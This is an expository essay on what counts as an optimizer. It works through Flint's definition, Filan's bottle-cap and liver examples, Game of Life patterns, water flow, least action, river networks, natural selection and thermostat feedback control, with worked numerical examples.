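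Retargetability separates the ball from the robot most clearly of the three. Robustness differs only in degree, and the robot makes the system more fragile in one respect, because a single wrong bit in its code can disable it, while hardly any microscopic change would keep a ball from rolling downhill. Duality also separates the two, but we can use it only if we can already tell which part is doing the optimizing. For retargetability, we only need to look for a small change that produces a new target. Reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley, and it would overcome obstacles just as well as before. No comparably small change would redirect the ball alone, because that would require reshaping the ground.

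However, retargetability doesn't distinguish the robot from a thermostat. A small turn of the dial gives the thermostat a new target, which it can reach without a plan.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) argues against a popular kind of definition, in which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap would count as an optimizer of the water level under this definition, because it keeps much more water in the bottle than there would be without it.

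Filan didn't find this example very compelling, because Yudkowsky's message-length condition already excludes the cap, which takes fewer words to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimizer. So Filan added his liver, which is complicated and difficult to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine the liver doing anything else that would make him much richer. But it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

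One commenter suggested that both objects are products of real optimizers, and that the definition should cover anything "downstream" from one. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the crust.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan found that such definitions can also exclude things that do optimize. The title refers to a kind of thought experiment in which someone acts on her own decision, but a bystander would have made her do the same thing if she had hesitated. Similarly, suppose a house has a second thermostat that takes over if the first one fails. Removing the first thermostat would make no difference to the temperature, so under these definitions it wouldn't count as optimizing the temperature, even though it is the one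 controlling the heating.

Flint excludes the bottle cap for two reasons. First, the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Second, if someone moves a water molecule outside, it does not tend to go back in.

This excludes the ordinary cap, but it creates a problem with another one. A commenter under Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, with its own manufacturing arms, that is determined to stay on its bottle. The commenter distinguished the two by how robustly they stay on, since an ordinary cap does so only in a narrow range of circumstances, while this one would stay on even if people tried hard to remove it. But if the superintelligent cap never comes off, it too starts in the target set and stays there, so Flint's definition excludes it. With the larger basin required, a system can qualify by repairing damage but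 not by preventing it. We could drop the requirement and rely on robustness alone, but then the ordinary cap would be a very weak optimizing system.

Flint agrees that a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system. He declines to say whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing, and compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

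That doesn't quite answer Filan, who asked whether his liver optimizes his income. He was willing to say that it sort of optimizes some aspects of his digestion. Flint's own test can help. The liver breaks down extra toxins that enter the blood, but it carries on as before if money disappears from the bank account. It is the person who looks for more work. So we can say which quantity a part helps to restore, even if we can't say which part is "the optimizer".

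Filan also wanted a definition that programmers could check from a controller's code before running it, which no test of this kind provides. He worried that they might train a controller without realizing that it does optimization of its own. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition. Definitions based on internal search are attempts to provide one.

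### What counts as a target

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but he doesn't say how to measure either. Counting states has the same weakness here as in calculating optimization power, where a longer list of possible outcomes raises the score. Adding irrelevant variables that always return to zero would make any system's basin look larger.

Some goals also have no target set. Someone who wants as much money as possible will never fully reach that goal, and Flint notes that his example of the earner has "a continuous gradient" instead of a fixed endpoint. The review of his essay recommended utility functions for this reason. We could then call a system optimizing if its utility keeps rising despite disturbances. But some utility function will fit almost any behavior, so we would need another rule to exclude the contrived ones.

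Flint's definition handles fairly well the trivial case in which someone declares a target after the fact to fit a single run. Suppose the target is the final arrangement of the billiard balls. If we repeat the shot and move one ball halfway through, the balls stop somewhere else, so the test excludes that target. But it doesn't exclude trivial targets that fit every run, such as "all balls at rest".

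Another objection is that some solvers do not recover from disturbance. To minimize (x − 3)² + 1, a program can take the derivative, 2(x − 3), set it equal to zero and solve for x = 3 by algebra. This solves the problem as well as gradient descent does, but the program has no running estimate that moves toward 3, so if someone overwrites a number halfway through, the answer will be wrong.

It seems better to say that this program solves a problem without being an optimizing system. The physical computer running it does pass through a series of states until 3 is in its memory, but the same is true of every program that finishes, and the computer doesn't recover from the overwriting. The program can still be part of an optimizing system, for example if a machine runs it again after each disturbance and acts on the answer.

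Many solvers combine both methods. A program that solves quadratic equations with the standard formula may calculate the square root by refining an estimate step by step. The program can recover if someone overwrites that estimate, but not if someone overwrites one of the equation's coefficients. It therefore contains an optimizing system whose target is the square root, not the solution to the whole problem.

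### Attractors and entropy

Mathematicians already called what Flint describes an *attractor*. In *dynamical systems theory*, the study of how states change over time under fixed rules, an attractor is a set of states toward which a system tends from a range of starting states. Flint acknowledges the connection. The square root program has a fixed-point attractor, which is a single state. A limit cycle is an attractor that is a repeating loop.

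Flint gives a satellite's orbit as an example of a limit cycle, but this contradicts his own conclusion about the satellite. Nearby paths have to approach a limit cycle, but a pushed satellite stays in its new orbit. A pendulum clock is a better example because it settles back into its usual swing after a small push.

If every attractor counts as an optimizer, very simple systems count too, which bothers people who care about optimization because they find it surprising or impressive. The review of Flint's essay suggested that agents, the class that Dovetail finds more interesting, differ from simple attractors in being able to learn. An agent can steer toward its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas a ball rolls to the bottom of the valley it is in. The reviewer thought this distinction mattered for discussions of risk, because without it pandemics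 and runaway global warming would belong in the same category as AI, though they need very different solutions.

The second law of thermodynamics raises a more basic difficulty, because it implies that any isolated system eventually runs down. If we left the tree in its sealed cube for long enough, it would use up its energy and decay into a uniform mixture, so strictly speaking the system does not tend toward a full-grown tree forever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only where the system tends up to some time T.

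Flint argues that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system with maximum disorder as its target, because nearly all of its possible states are already at or near maximum disorder. The target set would therefore be almost as large as the basin.

The laws of motion are also reversible in their finest detail, so two different complete states of an isolated system can never turn into the same one. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) concludes that optimization can reduce the entropy of a part of the world but not of the whole. A ball that starts higher on the slope comes to rest in the same place as one that starts lower, but it leaves the ground and the air slightly warmer, so the difference between the two starts is preserved in the heat. When we say that many states lead to a few, we must therefore mean part of the state, such as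 the position of the ball. If we counted the possible states of every atom, we would find more with the ball at the bottom and the ground warm than with the ball still on the slope.

### A test in the Game of Life

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, looked for exact definitions of robustness and retargetability in a very simple world. The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970 (Wikipedia, *Conway's Game of Life*). It runs on an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. The starting board determines every later one, because each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbors. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

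Nothing in this world marks where an agent stops and its environment begins, so Krakovna and Kumar draw the line themselves. They take a pattern p with finitely many live cells and place it on a board c, which they call a context. The combined board is c(p). If C is a set of contexts and P is a set of target boards, then

p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the board c(p) eventually reaches P

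The basin of attraction is the largest set C for which this holds. Disturbances have to be on the board from the start. To disturb p at step 50, one places a moving pattern on the initial board so that it will hit p at that step, rather than changing a cell during the run.

The counterpart to the ball in the valley is the *eater*, a small pattern that stays in one place. A *glider* is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. When a glider runs into an eater in the right way, the glider disappears and the eater regains its shape. C contains boards with such gliders on their way to the eater, and P contains only the board with no other pattern but the eater. The glider is the counterpart to the satellite, because a collision can redirect it and it doesn't return to its old path.

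They compare the *block*, a square of four live cells, to the bottle cap, and don't count it as an optimizing system. It is small enough to work through by hand. Each of its cells has three live neighbors, so nothing changes from one step to the next. If we delete one cell, the other three still have two live neighbors each and survive, while the empty corner has exactly three and comes back to life. The block has repaired itself in one step. Now suppose we add a live cell next to the top row instead:

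```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
. . .    . # .    . # .    . # .    . . .
# # #    # . #    # . #    . # .    . . .
# # .    # . #    . . .    . . .    . . .
```

At the start, the middle cell of the top row and the cell below it each have four live neighbors, so both die. After four steps, no live cells are left.

The block therefore recovers from losing any one of its cells, but one extra cell can destroy it. Taken literally, Flint's definition makes it a tiny optimizing system, since five starting patterns (the block and its four three-cell remnants) all lead to one. Krakovna and Kumar are right that someone can easily knock it out of its state, but to exclude it we have to decide how much robustness is enough. They consider measuring the sizes of C and P by counting patterns, counting live cells, or using the length of the shortest description, but they leave the choice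 open.

They also had to correct an early result, which counted the empty board as an optimizing system because one or two stray live cells on it will die out. They realized that stray cells also die out in the empty space around any other finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify.

A pattern is retargetable if small changes can make it robust for each of several targets. A glider gun, which sends out an endless stream of gliders, can be rotated to aim at any quarter of the board. Rotation is a small change if we measure the length of the instruction, but a large one if we count the cells that differ. Another example is a Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer, which people have built inside the Game of Life. It can be made to produce a different result by writing a different input on its tape, which is a small change by all the measures considered.

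The Turing machine also shows why it may be hard for a pattern to be both retargetable and robust. If a small change to the input can give the machine a new target, a stray glider that hits the tape might make that change by accident. The robot in the valley has the same weakness, since the reversed sign that sends the ball uphill could come from its owner or from a memory fault.

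## Water flowing downhill and other natural processes

Water can run from a hilltop to a pond without measuring or comparing anything because gravity and the push of the ground move it along the slope beneath it. Ground farther away has no effect until the water reaches it. Flint's ball in a valley moves for the same reason.

Computer models of drainage use a similar rule. *A Global High-Resolution Hydrological Model* (2026), which simulates lakes and seas on Mars, divides the surface into cells and sends water from each cell down the steepest slope to one of its eight neighbors. The computer has to compare the eight slopes, but real water doesn't, because the forces on it add up to a push in one direction.

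### A drop and a stream on seven cells

Imagine a strip of ground seven cells long, with these heights in meters:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A drop released in cell 1 runs to cell 2 and then to cell 3. Both neighbors of cell 3 are higher, so the drop stops there, three meters above the lowest cell. A drop released in cell 4 runs to the right, where the slope is steeper, and ends in cell 7. The strip therefore has two basins of attraction, cells 1 to 3 and cells 4 to 7.

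This assumes that friction uses up the drop's speed. A frictionless ball released at 5 meters could climb back to any height below 5 meters. It would roll over the ridge in cell 4 and continue to the end, even though it has no more foresight than the drop that stopped.

Now suppose a spring feeds cell 1 continuously. The water collects in cell 3 until its surface reaches 4 meters. If each cell covers one square meter, this takes a cubic meter of water, or roughly 20 million drops. After that, the water runs over the ridge and down to cell 7. The Mars model likewise fills each hollow up to its *spillover point*, the lowest place where water can overflow, and passes the excess to the next hollow.

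The water overflows at the lowest part of the rim, whatever lies beyond it. Suppose the spring is in cell 3, cells 1 and 2 are only 3.5 meters high, and a shallow pit lies to their left. The water now spills to the left and fills the pit before any crosses the ridge, even though the lowest ground is on the right.

Water can also remove a barrier. *Accelerating a fluvial incision and landscape evolution model with parallelism* (2018), a paper on simulating eroding landscapes, describes hollows as usually temporary, because erosion eventually fills them or cuts an outlet.

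Whether water gets stuck at an obstacle depends on how much water we include in the system and how long we watch. A single drop gets stuck, but a stream eventually gets past. The ability to get past obstacles therefore doesn't distinguish agents from streams, although people often use it to contrast agents with water. They differ in how they get past. A stream has to fill every hollow it runs into, while someone with a map can walk around the hollow without entering it.

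### Romeo, the iron filings and the rock

The psychologist William James gave a version of this contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they stay pressed against it and never go around the edge. Air bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck under an upturned jar, though moving down a little toward the rim would free them. Romeo heads for Juliet as directly as the filings head for the magnet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. A frog under the jar explores until it swims down and out beneath the rim.

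William James writes that iron filings drawn to a magnet follow a fixed path, and accidents determine whether they reach it. Romeo can change his path to Juliet indefinitely, because for him "it is the end which is fixed". James takes the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of a mind.

Yudkowsky and his fellow AI safety researcher Nate Soares use a similar example in *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A physicist may casually say that a rolling rock "wants" to be closer to the center of the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares would start to call the rock's behavior "wantlike" only if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines high on the mountain. They also count the behavior of amoebas and thermostats as wantlike, so they don't require a mind.

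Both examples suggest testing whether something still gets to the place it tends to go when a barrier is in the way. Something can pass this test without choosing anything, either because there is a lot of it or because it moves randomly. If someone dams a stream, the water rises until it runs over or around the dam, and it reaches the sea by a different path. Perfume from an open bottle gets around a wall because its molecules move in all directions at random.

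The ravine example sets a stricter test, because the rock would have to turn before it got stuck. A stream fails because it runs into each hollow and has to fill it. A cart with a feeler in front could pass if the feeler turned the wheels away from every sudden dip. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the cart as wantlike, just as they accept the thermostat, but we couldn't conclude that it had planned a route.

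James's chapter also contains evidence that casts doubt on his test. When the physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed frogs' cerebral hemispheres and put the frogs under the jar, they often still swam down and escaped. In another experiment, a headless frog with acid on its right knee wiped the knee with its right foot. After the experimenter cut off that foot, the frog often used the left one instead.

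Goltz concluded that the hemispheres aren't the only seat of a frog's intelligence, and others thought the spinal cord had purposes. James leaves open whether they were right. A simpler mechanism could produce the same behavior if irritation that continues after the first movement triggers a second. James observes that the frog's wiping movements are almost as regular as those of a jumping-jack, a toy whose legs twitch when someone pulls a string. He also concedes that an observer who can't perceive an animal's consciousness might not be able to tell its automatic acts from its voluntary ones.

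Failing the test doesn't prove much either. A prisoner may know exactly where he wants to go and have several plans for getting there, but be unable to leave a locked cell.

### Does a thrown ball minimize anything?

The *principle of least action* seems to attribute much more foresight to matter than a rolling ball has. The physicist Richard Feynman explains it in *A special lecture*, a chapter of his *Lectures on Physics*. For a thrown ball, the *action* of a path is the kinetic energy (the energy of motion) minus the potential energy (here, the energy of height), added up over the whole flight:

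S = ∫ (kinetic energy − potential energy) dt

Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. We can imagine many other motions that start and end at the same place and the same times. If gravity accelerates the ball at 10 m/s² and we consider only paths of the form x = h·t·(2 − t), which rise to a peak of h meters, the action comes to (4h² − 40h)/3:

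| Peak height (m) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (joule-seconds) | −28 | −32 | −33.3 | −32 | −28 |

The action is lowest for a peak of 5 meters, which is how high the ball goes. It can look as if the ball compared whole flights before leaving the hand.

Feynman explains why no such comparison is necessary. If we could replace one short stretch of the path with another that had less action, the replacement would also lower the total. So on a path of least action, every stretch must have the least action for its own endpoints, however short it is. Over a very short stretch, the potential energy elsewhere doesn't matter, only how quickly it changes at that spot, and this rate of change gives the force. The condition on the whole path therefore turns into a condition at each moment:

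m · acceleration = −dV/dx

Here m is the mass, V is the potential energy and x is the height. This is Newton's law of motion, with the force written as the slope of V. A ball that responds only to the present force follows a path that satisfies the principle.

The principle also differs from an optimization process, whose end is easier to predict than its route. We have to specify where and when the ball will end up before we can use the principle to work out its route. If we throw the ball harder, it will be somewhere else after two seconds, and its path will satisfy the principle for that endpoint just as well. The principle doesn't single out any endpoint as a target, since every throw satisfies it.

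Nor does it explain why the drop stops in cell 3. Feynman points out that the principle applies only to forces that come from a potential energy, which excludes friction, and without friction the drop would never settle. (He adds that friction appears only when we ignore the microscopic details.)

The laws of motion require only that the action be *stationary*, not that it be least. The action is stationary when a tiny change in the path makes no difference to it, to a first approximation. The table shows this for a peak of 5 meters. Changing the peak by one meter raises the action by about 1.33, but changing it by a tenth of a meter raises it by only 0.013, a hundred times less. A stationary path can have the least action, but it can also be a *saddle point*, where some small changes raise the action and others lower it.

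Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, show that the action is a minimum over short enough stretches of motion. For forces that don't change with time, it is usually a saddle point over long enough stretches. It is never a maximum. They mention that both they and the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange had mistakenly claimed it could be.

They compare such a path to a rubber band on a slippery globe, stretched from the north pole along a great circle. If the band ends before the south pole, it follows the shortest route and snaps back when someone pulls it aside. If it continues past the south pole, it still snaps back after a small local pull, but pulling the whole band to one side makes it slide around to a shorter route on the other side of the globe.

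A mass bouncing on a spring shows how much this matters. Moriconi (2021), in *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action*, proves that its action is a minimum only if the motion lasts less than half a period, the time of one full bounce. Let τ be the duration, and change the true motion by adding κ·sin(πt/τ), which leaves both ends in place. The action changes by

(m·κ²·τ/4) · (π²/τ² − ω²)

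where ω is 2π divided by the period. When τ is longer than half a period, the second bracket is negative, so the altered path has less action than the real one. Making κ larger lowers the action without limit, so no path has the least action at all. The mass goes on bouncing exactly as before. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) finds saddle points of the same kind for a system that doesn't conserve energy.

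Quantum mechanics complicates the claim that nothing considers the alternatives. Feynman asks whether a particle "smells" the neighboring paths and answers that, in a way, it does. Every possible path contributes to the probability that the particle will arrive at a given place. Where neighboring paths differ greatly in action, their contributions cancel out, and where the action is stationary, they reinforce each other. Blocking the neighboring paths changes what the particle does, as in the diffraction of light, so paths that the particle doesn't appear to take have physical effects. But the contributions are simply added up, in the same way for every destination, and nothing rates the paths or keeps the best one.

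### How rivers come to waste little energy

In the short term, water simply follows the slope of a hillside, but over thousands of years it also reshapes the ground, forming river networks that look surprisingly efficient.

Rodríguez-Iturbe, Rinaldo and colleagues (1992), in *Energy Dissipation, Runoff Production, and the Three-Dimensional Structure of River Basins*, derived the main features of river networks from three principles. Water loses as little energy as possible in each link of the network, loses the same amount per unit of channel area everywhere, and loses as little as possible across the network as a whole. This work led to the *optimal channel network*, a model in which a computer searches for the drainage pattern that loses the least energy.

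The computer divides a river basin into a grid and draws a tree of channels that drains every cell. If A is the number of cells whose water passes through a given cell, the flow there is roughly proportional to A. Measurements show that big rivers are flatter than small ones, with a slope roughly proportional to 1/√A. The energy the water loses in a cell depends on the flow times the drop in height, so it is proportional to √A, and the whole network loses

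H = Σ √A, summed over all cells

Two parallel channels that each carry the water of 8 cells lose a total of 2√8, or about 5.7 units, per cell of length. One channel carrying the water of all 16 loses only 4. Merging streams therefore reduces the loss per cell of length, but it also makes some of the water take a longer route, and the best tree balances these two effects.

Rinaldo, Rigon and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution and selection of river networks*, compare two ways of searching for such trees. A *greedy* search redirects one link at a time and keeps the change only if H falls. It may get stuck in a *local minimum*, a network that no single change improves even though much better ones exist. *Simulated annealing* also accepts many changes that raise H at first, then gradually fewer, so it can get out of local minima and approach the best network.

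The networks from the two searches can be compared with real rivers using the share of places in a basin that drain an area of at least a. This share falls roughly as a^(−β), and in real basins β is 0.43 ± 0.02. The greedy search produces networks that match this value, although it is the worse search of the two. Slow annealing with few constraints gives 0.50 ± 0.005, which agrees with the exact value of 0.50 for the global minimum.

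River lengths support the same conclusion. The length of the longest stream in a basin grows with the basin's area to the power of about 0.57, compared with 0.5 in a network at the global minimum. If one basin has 100 times the area of another, its longest stream is about 14 times longer, whereas it would be 10 times longer at the global minimum.

Rinaldo and colleagues call nature's search "myopic". *An Analytical and Numerical Study of Optimal Channel Networks* also concludes that real rivers soon get trapped in a local minimum. *Local minimal energy landscapes in river networks* says this is because only exceptional events can radically change a river's course. Like the drop in cell 3, the network is stuck at a low point, but one of total energy loss rather than height.

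The greedy search works differently from a river, though, because the computer compares the energy loss of the whole basin with and without each change before accepting it. Nothing in a river calculates that total. Water wears away the ground faster where there is more of it and where the slope is steeper, so a channel that happens to get more water cuts deeper and then draws in still more from the surrounding land.

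Rinaldo and colleagues connect the two mathematically. In their equation for the landscape, the ground at each point rises through uplift, wears down through erosion and becomes smoother over time. They show that any network at a local minimum of H, with the slopes that match its flows, gives a landscape that this equation leaves unchanged. However, some unchanging landscapes are not local minima. As with least action, we can describe the result of a local law as minimizing a global quantity.

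A simulation in *Cellular Models for River Networks* supports this. Its rules describe only erosion and don't assume that anything is minimized, but in one sample H fell almost steadily by more than a tenth, from 7,600 to between 6,700 and 6,800. After that it fell by only about 1 percent in 50,000 steps.

The evidence that real rivers approach low energy loss is suggestive but incomplete. Researchers once thought that randomly drawn networks matched real rivers too. Rinaldo and colleagues explain that those earlier comparisons mostly counted how streams branch, a test that almost any branching network passes. Areas and lengths are harder to match, so the agreement with the greedy search is stronger evidence, though it is still an agreement between statistics. Strong and Mudd (2022), in *Explaining the climate sensitivity of junction geometry in global river networks*, tested the energy principle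 on the angles at which rivers meet around the world. The principle explained much of the variation in those angles but not why small tributaries tend to join large rivers on the outside of big bends.

An eroding landscape is an optimizing system by Flint's definition if we take the target to be river networks that lose little energy. Such networks form from many different starting landscapes, and a river will cut its bed again if someone partly fills it in. But a large number of networks meet this target, and the one that forms bears long-lasting traces of the starting landscape.

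### Natural selection

Natural selection also produces improvements without foresight, but it does so by acting on many variants. Organisms differ, they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and some leave more offspring than others. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand carries a gene that gives it 1 percent more offspring per generation. In a large population, the ratio of carriers to the rest grows by 1 percent each generation, so carriers make up half the population after about 700 generations. The gene becomes more common because it is copied more often, and nobody has to predict or even rate its usefulness.

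To compare this with water, let each of the seven cells stand for a version of a gene, with versions in lower cells leaving more offspring. Suppose that a mutation usually changes a version into one of its neighbors. A population in cell 3 stays there, because mutants in cells 2 and 4 leave fewer offspring and die out. The population can't reach the best version, in cell 7, for the same reason that the drop can't get there.

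Adding water fills the hollow, but adding bacteria doesn't change how many offspring each version leaves. A population can still cross the ridge by chance. Adding bacteria produces more mutations, and if a rare one leads straight from cell 3 to cell 5, its carriers do better at once and their descendants can continue to cell 7. In a small population, version 4 may also survive by luck long enough to mutate into version 5.

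Natural selection also differs from flowing water because it acts on many variants at once and retains the successful ones in the survivors' genes. A drop of water carries no record of the ground it has crossed. Eroded ground does keep a record of past water, but a river doesn't make competing copies of its channels. In Demski's terms, natural selection is a form of selection, though it tests each option in a real organism.

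A planner can reject a bad option after imagining its consequences, while natural selection eliminates a bad variant only when the organisms carrying it die or leave fewer offspring. A planner can also accept a loss now because it predicts a larger gain later. Natural selection can't favor a variant for the improvements it might make possible later.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that natural selection favors genes for what they did in the past. In a new environment, the same biochemistry can kill the organism. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. Where people have put up street lamps, many crawl inland and die.

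Natural selection can still produce things that work quite differently from itself. An animal's brain may predict and plan, even though natural selection produced it without predicting anything. Simpler products are far more common. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that mechanisms like thermostats appear wherever a cell or a body benefits from keeping some quantity within a certain range.

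## How a feedback controller works

A feedback controller has to measure the quantity it controls, whereas a river reaches the sea without measuring anything. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, also requires a control system to draw on a source of energy. A thermostat meets this requirement because its heater burns fuel. The requirement excludes a nail, which can hold a board still against strong forces but has no energy source.

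### Once around the loop

Suppose a room is at 18 °C and its thermostat is set to 20 °C. A sensor in the thermostat measures the air temperature. The thermostat compares this reading with the set point, and the difference of 2 °C is the *error*. Because the room is too cold, the thermostat switches on the heater. The heater is the *actuator*, the part that acts on the room. As it warms the air, the sensor's reading rises and the error shrinks. Engineers call this *negative feedback* because the action reduces the error that triggered it. If the switch were wired backwards, the heater would come on when the room was too warm and make it even warmer.

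A simple thermostat relies mainly on a piece of metal made from two thin strips welded together. The strips are different metals that expand by different amounts as they warm up, so the piece bends. *The Road to Wanting* describes how the piece can trip a switch when it reaches a certain curvature. Such a thermostat doesn't store the room's temperature as a number.

Feedback devices are much older than thermostats. *The Things We Do* describes the water clock of Ktesibios, which needed a steady flow. Water runs out of a full vessel faster than out of a nearly empty one, so he kept the vessel at a constant level with a mechanism much like a modern flush toilet's. In a toilet tank, a float rises with the water and closes a valve, and the set point is the height at which the valve shuts. *Selection vs Control* points out that more complex controllers, with many sensors and actuators, may have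 no single part that represents the target.

A heater that can only be on or off needs two switching temperatures. If it came on just below 20 °C and went off just above, a few seconds of heat or a slight draft would flip the switch, and the constant switching would wear out the equipment. So the switch might turn the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. At 20 °C, the heater is on if the room has been warming from 19.5 °C and off if it has been cooling from 20.5 °C. Engineers call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*.

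Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the room is near 20 °C. The room warms by 2 °C an hour with the heater on and cools by 2 °C an hour with it off. With a gap of one degree between the switch-on and switch-off temperatures, the heater runs for half an hour and then stays off for half an hour. A gap of a tenth of a degree would keep the room steadier, but the heater would switch every three minutes. When it is 10 °C outside, the room warms by 3 °C an hour and cools by only 1 °C an hour, so with the one-degree gap the heater runs for 20 minutes and stays off for an hour. It now runs a quarter of the time instead of half, even though the thermostat doesn't measure the outdoor temperature.

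### The room as an equation

Many heaters can also run at partial power. Let T be the room's temperature, T_out the temperature outside, and u the heater setting, from 0 for off to 1 for full power. A simple model of the room is

dT/dt = −(T − T_out)/τ + h·u

The left side is the rate at which the temperature changes. The first term on the right is the heat loss, which increases with the temperature difference between the room and the outside. The constant τ measures how well the room holds its heat. In an unheated room, the temperature difference falls to about 37 percent of its original value in a time τ. h is how fast the heater would warm the room at full power if no heat escaped. With τ = 10 hours and h = 4 °C per hour, the equation gives the rates in the on-off example.

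The temperature stops changing when the two terms cancel, at T = T_out + hτ·u. Here hτ is 40 °C, so a heater fixed at half power keeps the room 20 °C warmer than the outside. The room is a comfortable 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, but 30 °C when it is 10 °C outside.

A *proportional controller* sets the heater according to the size of the error:

u = K(20 − T)

K is the *gain*, or how strongly the controller responds to each degree of error. With K = 0.1, each degree below 20 adds a tenth of full power. Putting this rule into the formula for the final temperature gives T = T_out + 4(20 − T), and therefore

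T = 16 + T_out/5

The room settles at 16 °C when it is 0 °C outside and at 18 °C when it is 10 °C outside. The ten-degree change outside changes its temperature by only two degrees, compared with ten in the room with the fixed-output heater.

A heater could instead measure the outdoor temperature, T_out, and calculate the power it needs. For this room, the right setting is (20 − T_out)/40. The table compares this heater with the other two. It also adds a party whose guests would warm the room by 5 °C if the heater setting stayed the same, and an open window that doubles the rate of heat loss.

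| Conditions | Fixed heater | Heater with outdoor sensor | Proportional thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C outside | 20 °C | 20 °C | 16 °C |
| 10 °C outside | 30 °C | 20 °C | 18 °C |
| 0 °C outside, party | 25 °C | 25 °C | 17 °C |
| 0 °C outside, open window | 10 °C | 10 °C | 13.3 °C |

The outdoor sensor corrects perfectly for the weather and does nothing about the guests or the window. The thermostat reduces the effect of all of them without identifying any, because each one changes the temperature at its sensor. Kennaway considers it a common mistake to think that controllers work by sensing disturbances and calculating how to offset them. Such a device would leave every disturbance it didn't sense unopposed, and any inaccuracy in its model of the room would add to the error. He accepts that designers can improve a controller by adding such a calculation, but not that the calculation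 can replace measuring the controlled quantity itself. (Whether good control requires a world model in some less obvious form is a separate question.)

### Why an error remains

The proportional thermostat never gets the room to 20 °C in cold weather, because at 20 °C the error would be zero and the heater would be off. The room would then cool until the error was large enough for the heater to replace the heat being lost. When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 16 °C, where the error of 4 degrees produces a heater setting of 0.4, which is just enough to keep the room 16 degrees warmer than the outside.

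Increasing K to 1 raises these final temperatures to about 19.5 and 19.8 °C, but no finite K brings the error to zero. Adding a constant half power to the rule, so that u = 0.5 + 0.1(20 − T), makes the room settle at exactly 20 °C on a freezing day, but at 22 °C when it is 10 °C outside.

*Integral action* adjusts that constant automatically. The controller adds up its past errors in a running total, I, and uses the total as part of the heater setting:

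u = K(20 − T) + I, where dI/dt = k(20 − T)

I grows while the room is below 20 °C and shrinks while it is above, so the system can settle only when the error is zero. Suppose we add this term to the controller after the room has settled at 16 °C, with k = 0.01 per hour for each degree of error. The room reaches about 18.1 °C after ten hours and 19.5 °C after a day, and after two days it is within 0.05 °C of the set point. By then I has risen to 0.5. If the weather warms to 10 °C, I gradually falls to 0.25. An engineer who knew how the room gains and loses heat could work out the outdoor temperature from I, although the controller never measured it.

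### Delay and overcorrection

Stronger correction leaves a smaller error, but too high a gain causes problems because corrections take time to have an effect. Suppose the water in a shower is 8 °C too cold and takes two minutes to get from the tap to the person showering. Once a minute, he turns the tap to correct for some fraction of the error he feels at that moment. The table shows how many degrees too cold the water is, with negative numbers for water that is too hot.

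| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a quarter of the error | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Corrects all of it | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Corrects 125 percent of it | 8 | 8 | −2 | −12 | −9.5 | 5.5 | 17.4 | 10.5 |

If he corrects the whole error each time, he corrects again at minute 1 because the water is still cold, even though his first turn has already dealt with the error. The water then alternates between too hot and too cold forever. With slightly stronger corrections, the swings grow.

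Kennaway's rule of thumb is that a simple integral controller is stable only if its gain is below about 1 divided by the delay. The proportional thermostat has a similar limit. With K = 0.1, the room's temperature still settles if the heat takes as long as four and a half hours to reach the sensor. With K = 1, the remaining error on a freezing day is eight times smaller, but a delay of only 25 minutes makes the swings grow until the heater alternates between off and full power.

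The same thing can happen in a nervous system. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, imagined a machine that steers toward a moving light and overshoots. Each overshoot produces a stronger signal to turn back, so the machine swings more and more widely until it misses the light. They found this strikingly similar to the behavior of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious problem at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

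### A thermometer stuck at 67 °F

*The Road to Wanting* describes a thermostat that turns on the heat below 70 °F (21 °C) and whose thermometer is stuck at 67 °F (19.4 °C). The heater runs continuously, but the thermostat doesn't detect a problem when the reading stays the same after days of heating, because it never predicted what the heater would do. It also can't search for another action or learn from what happened.

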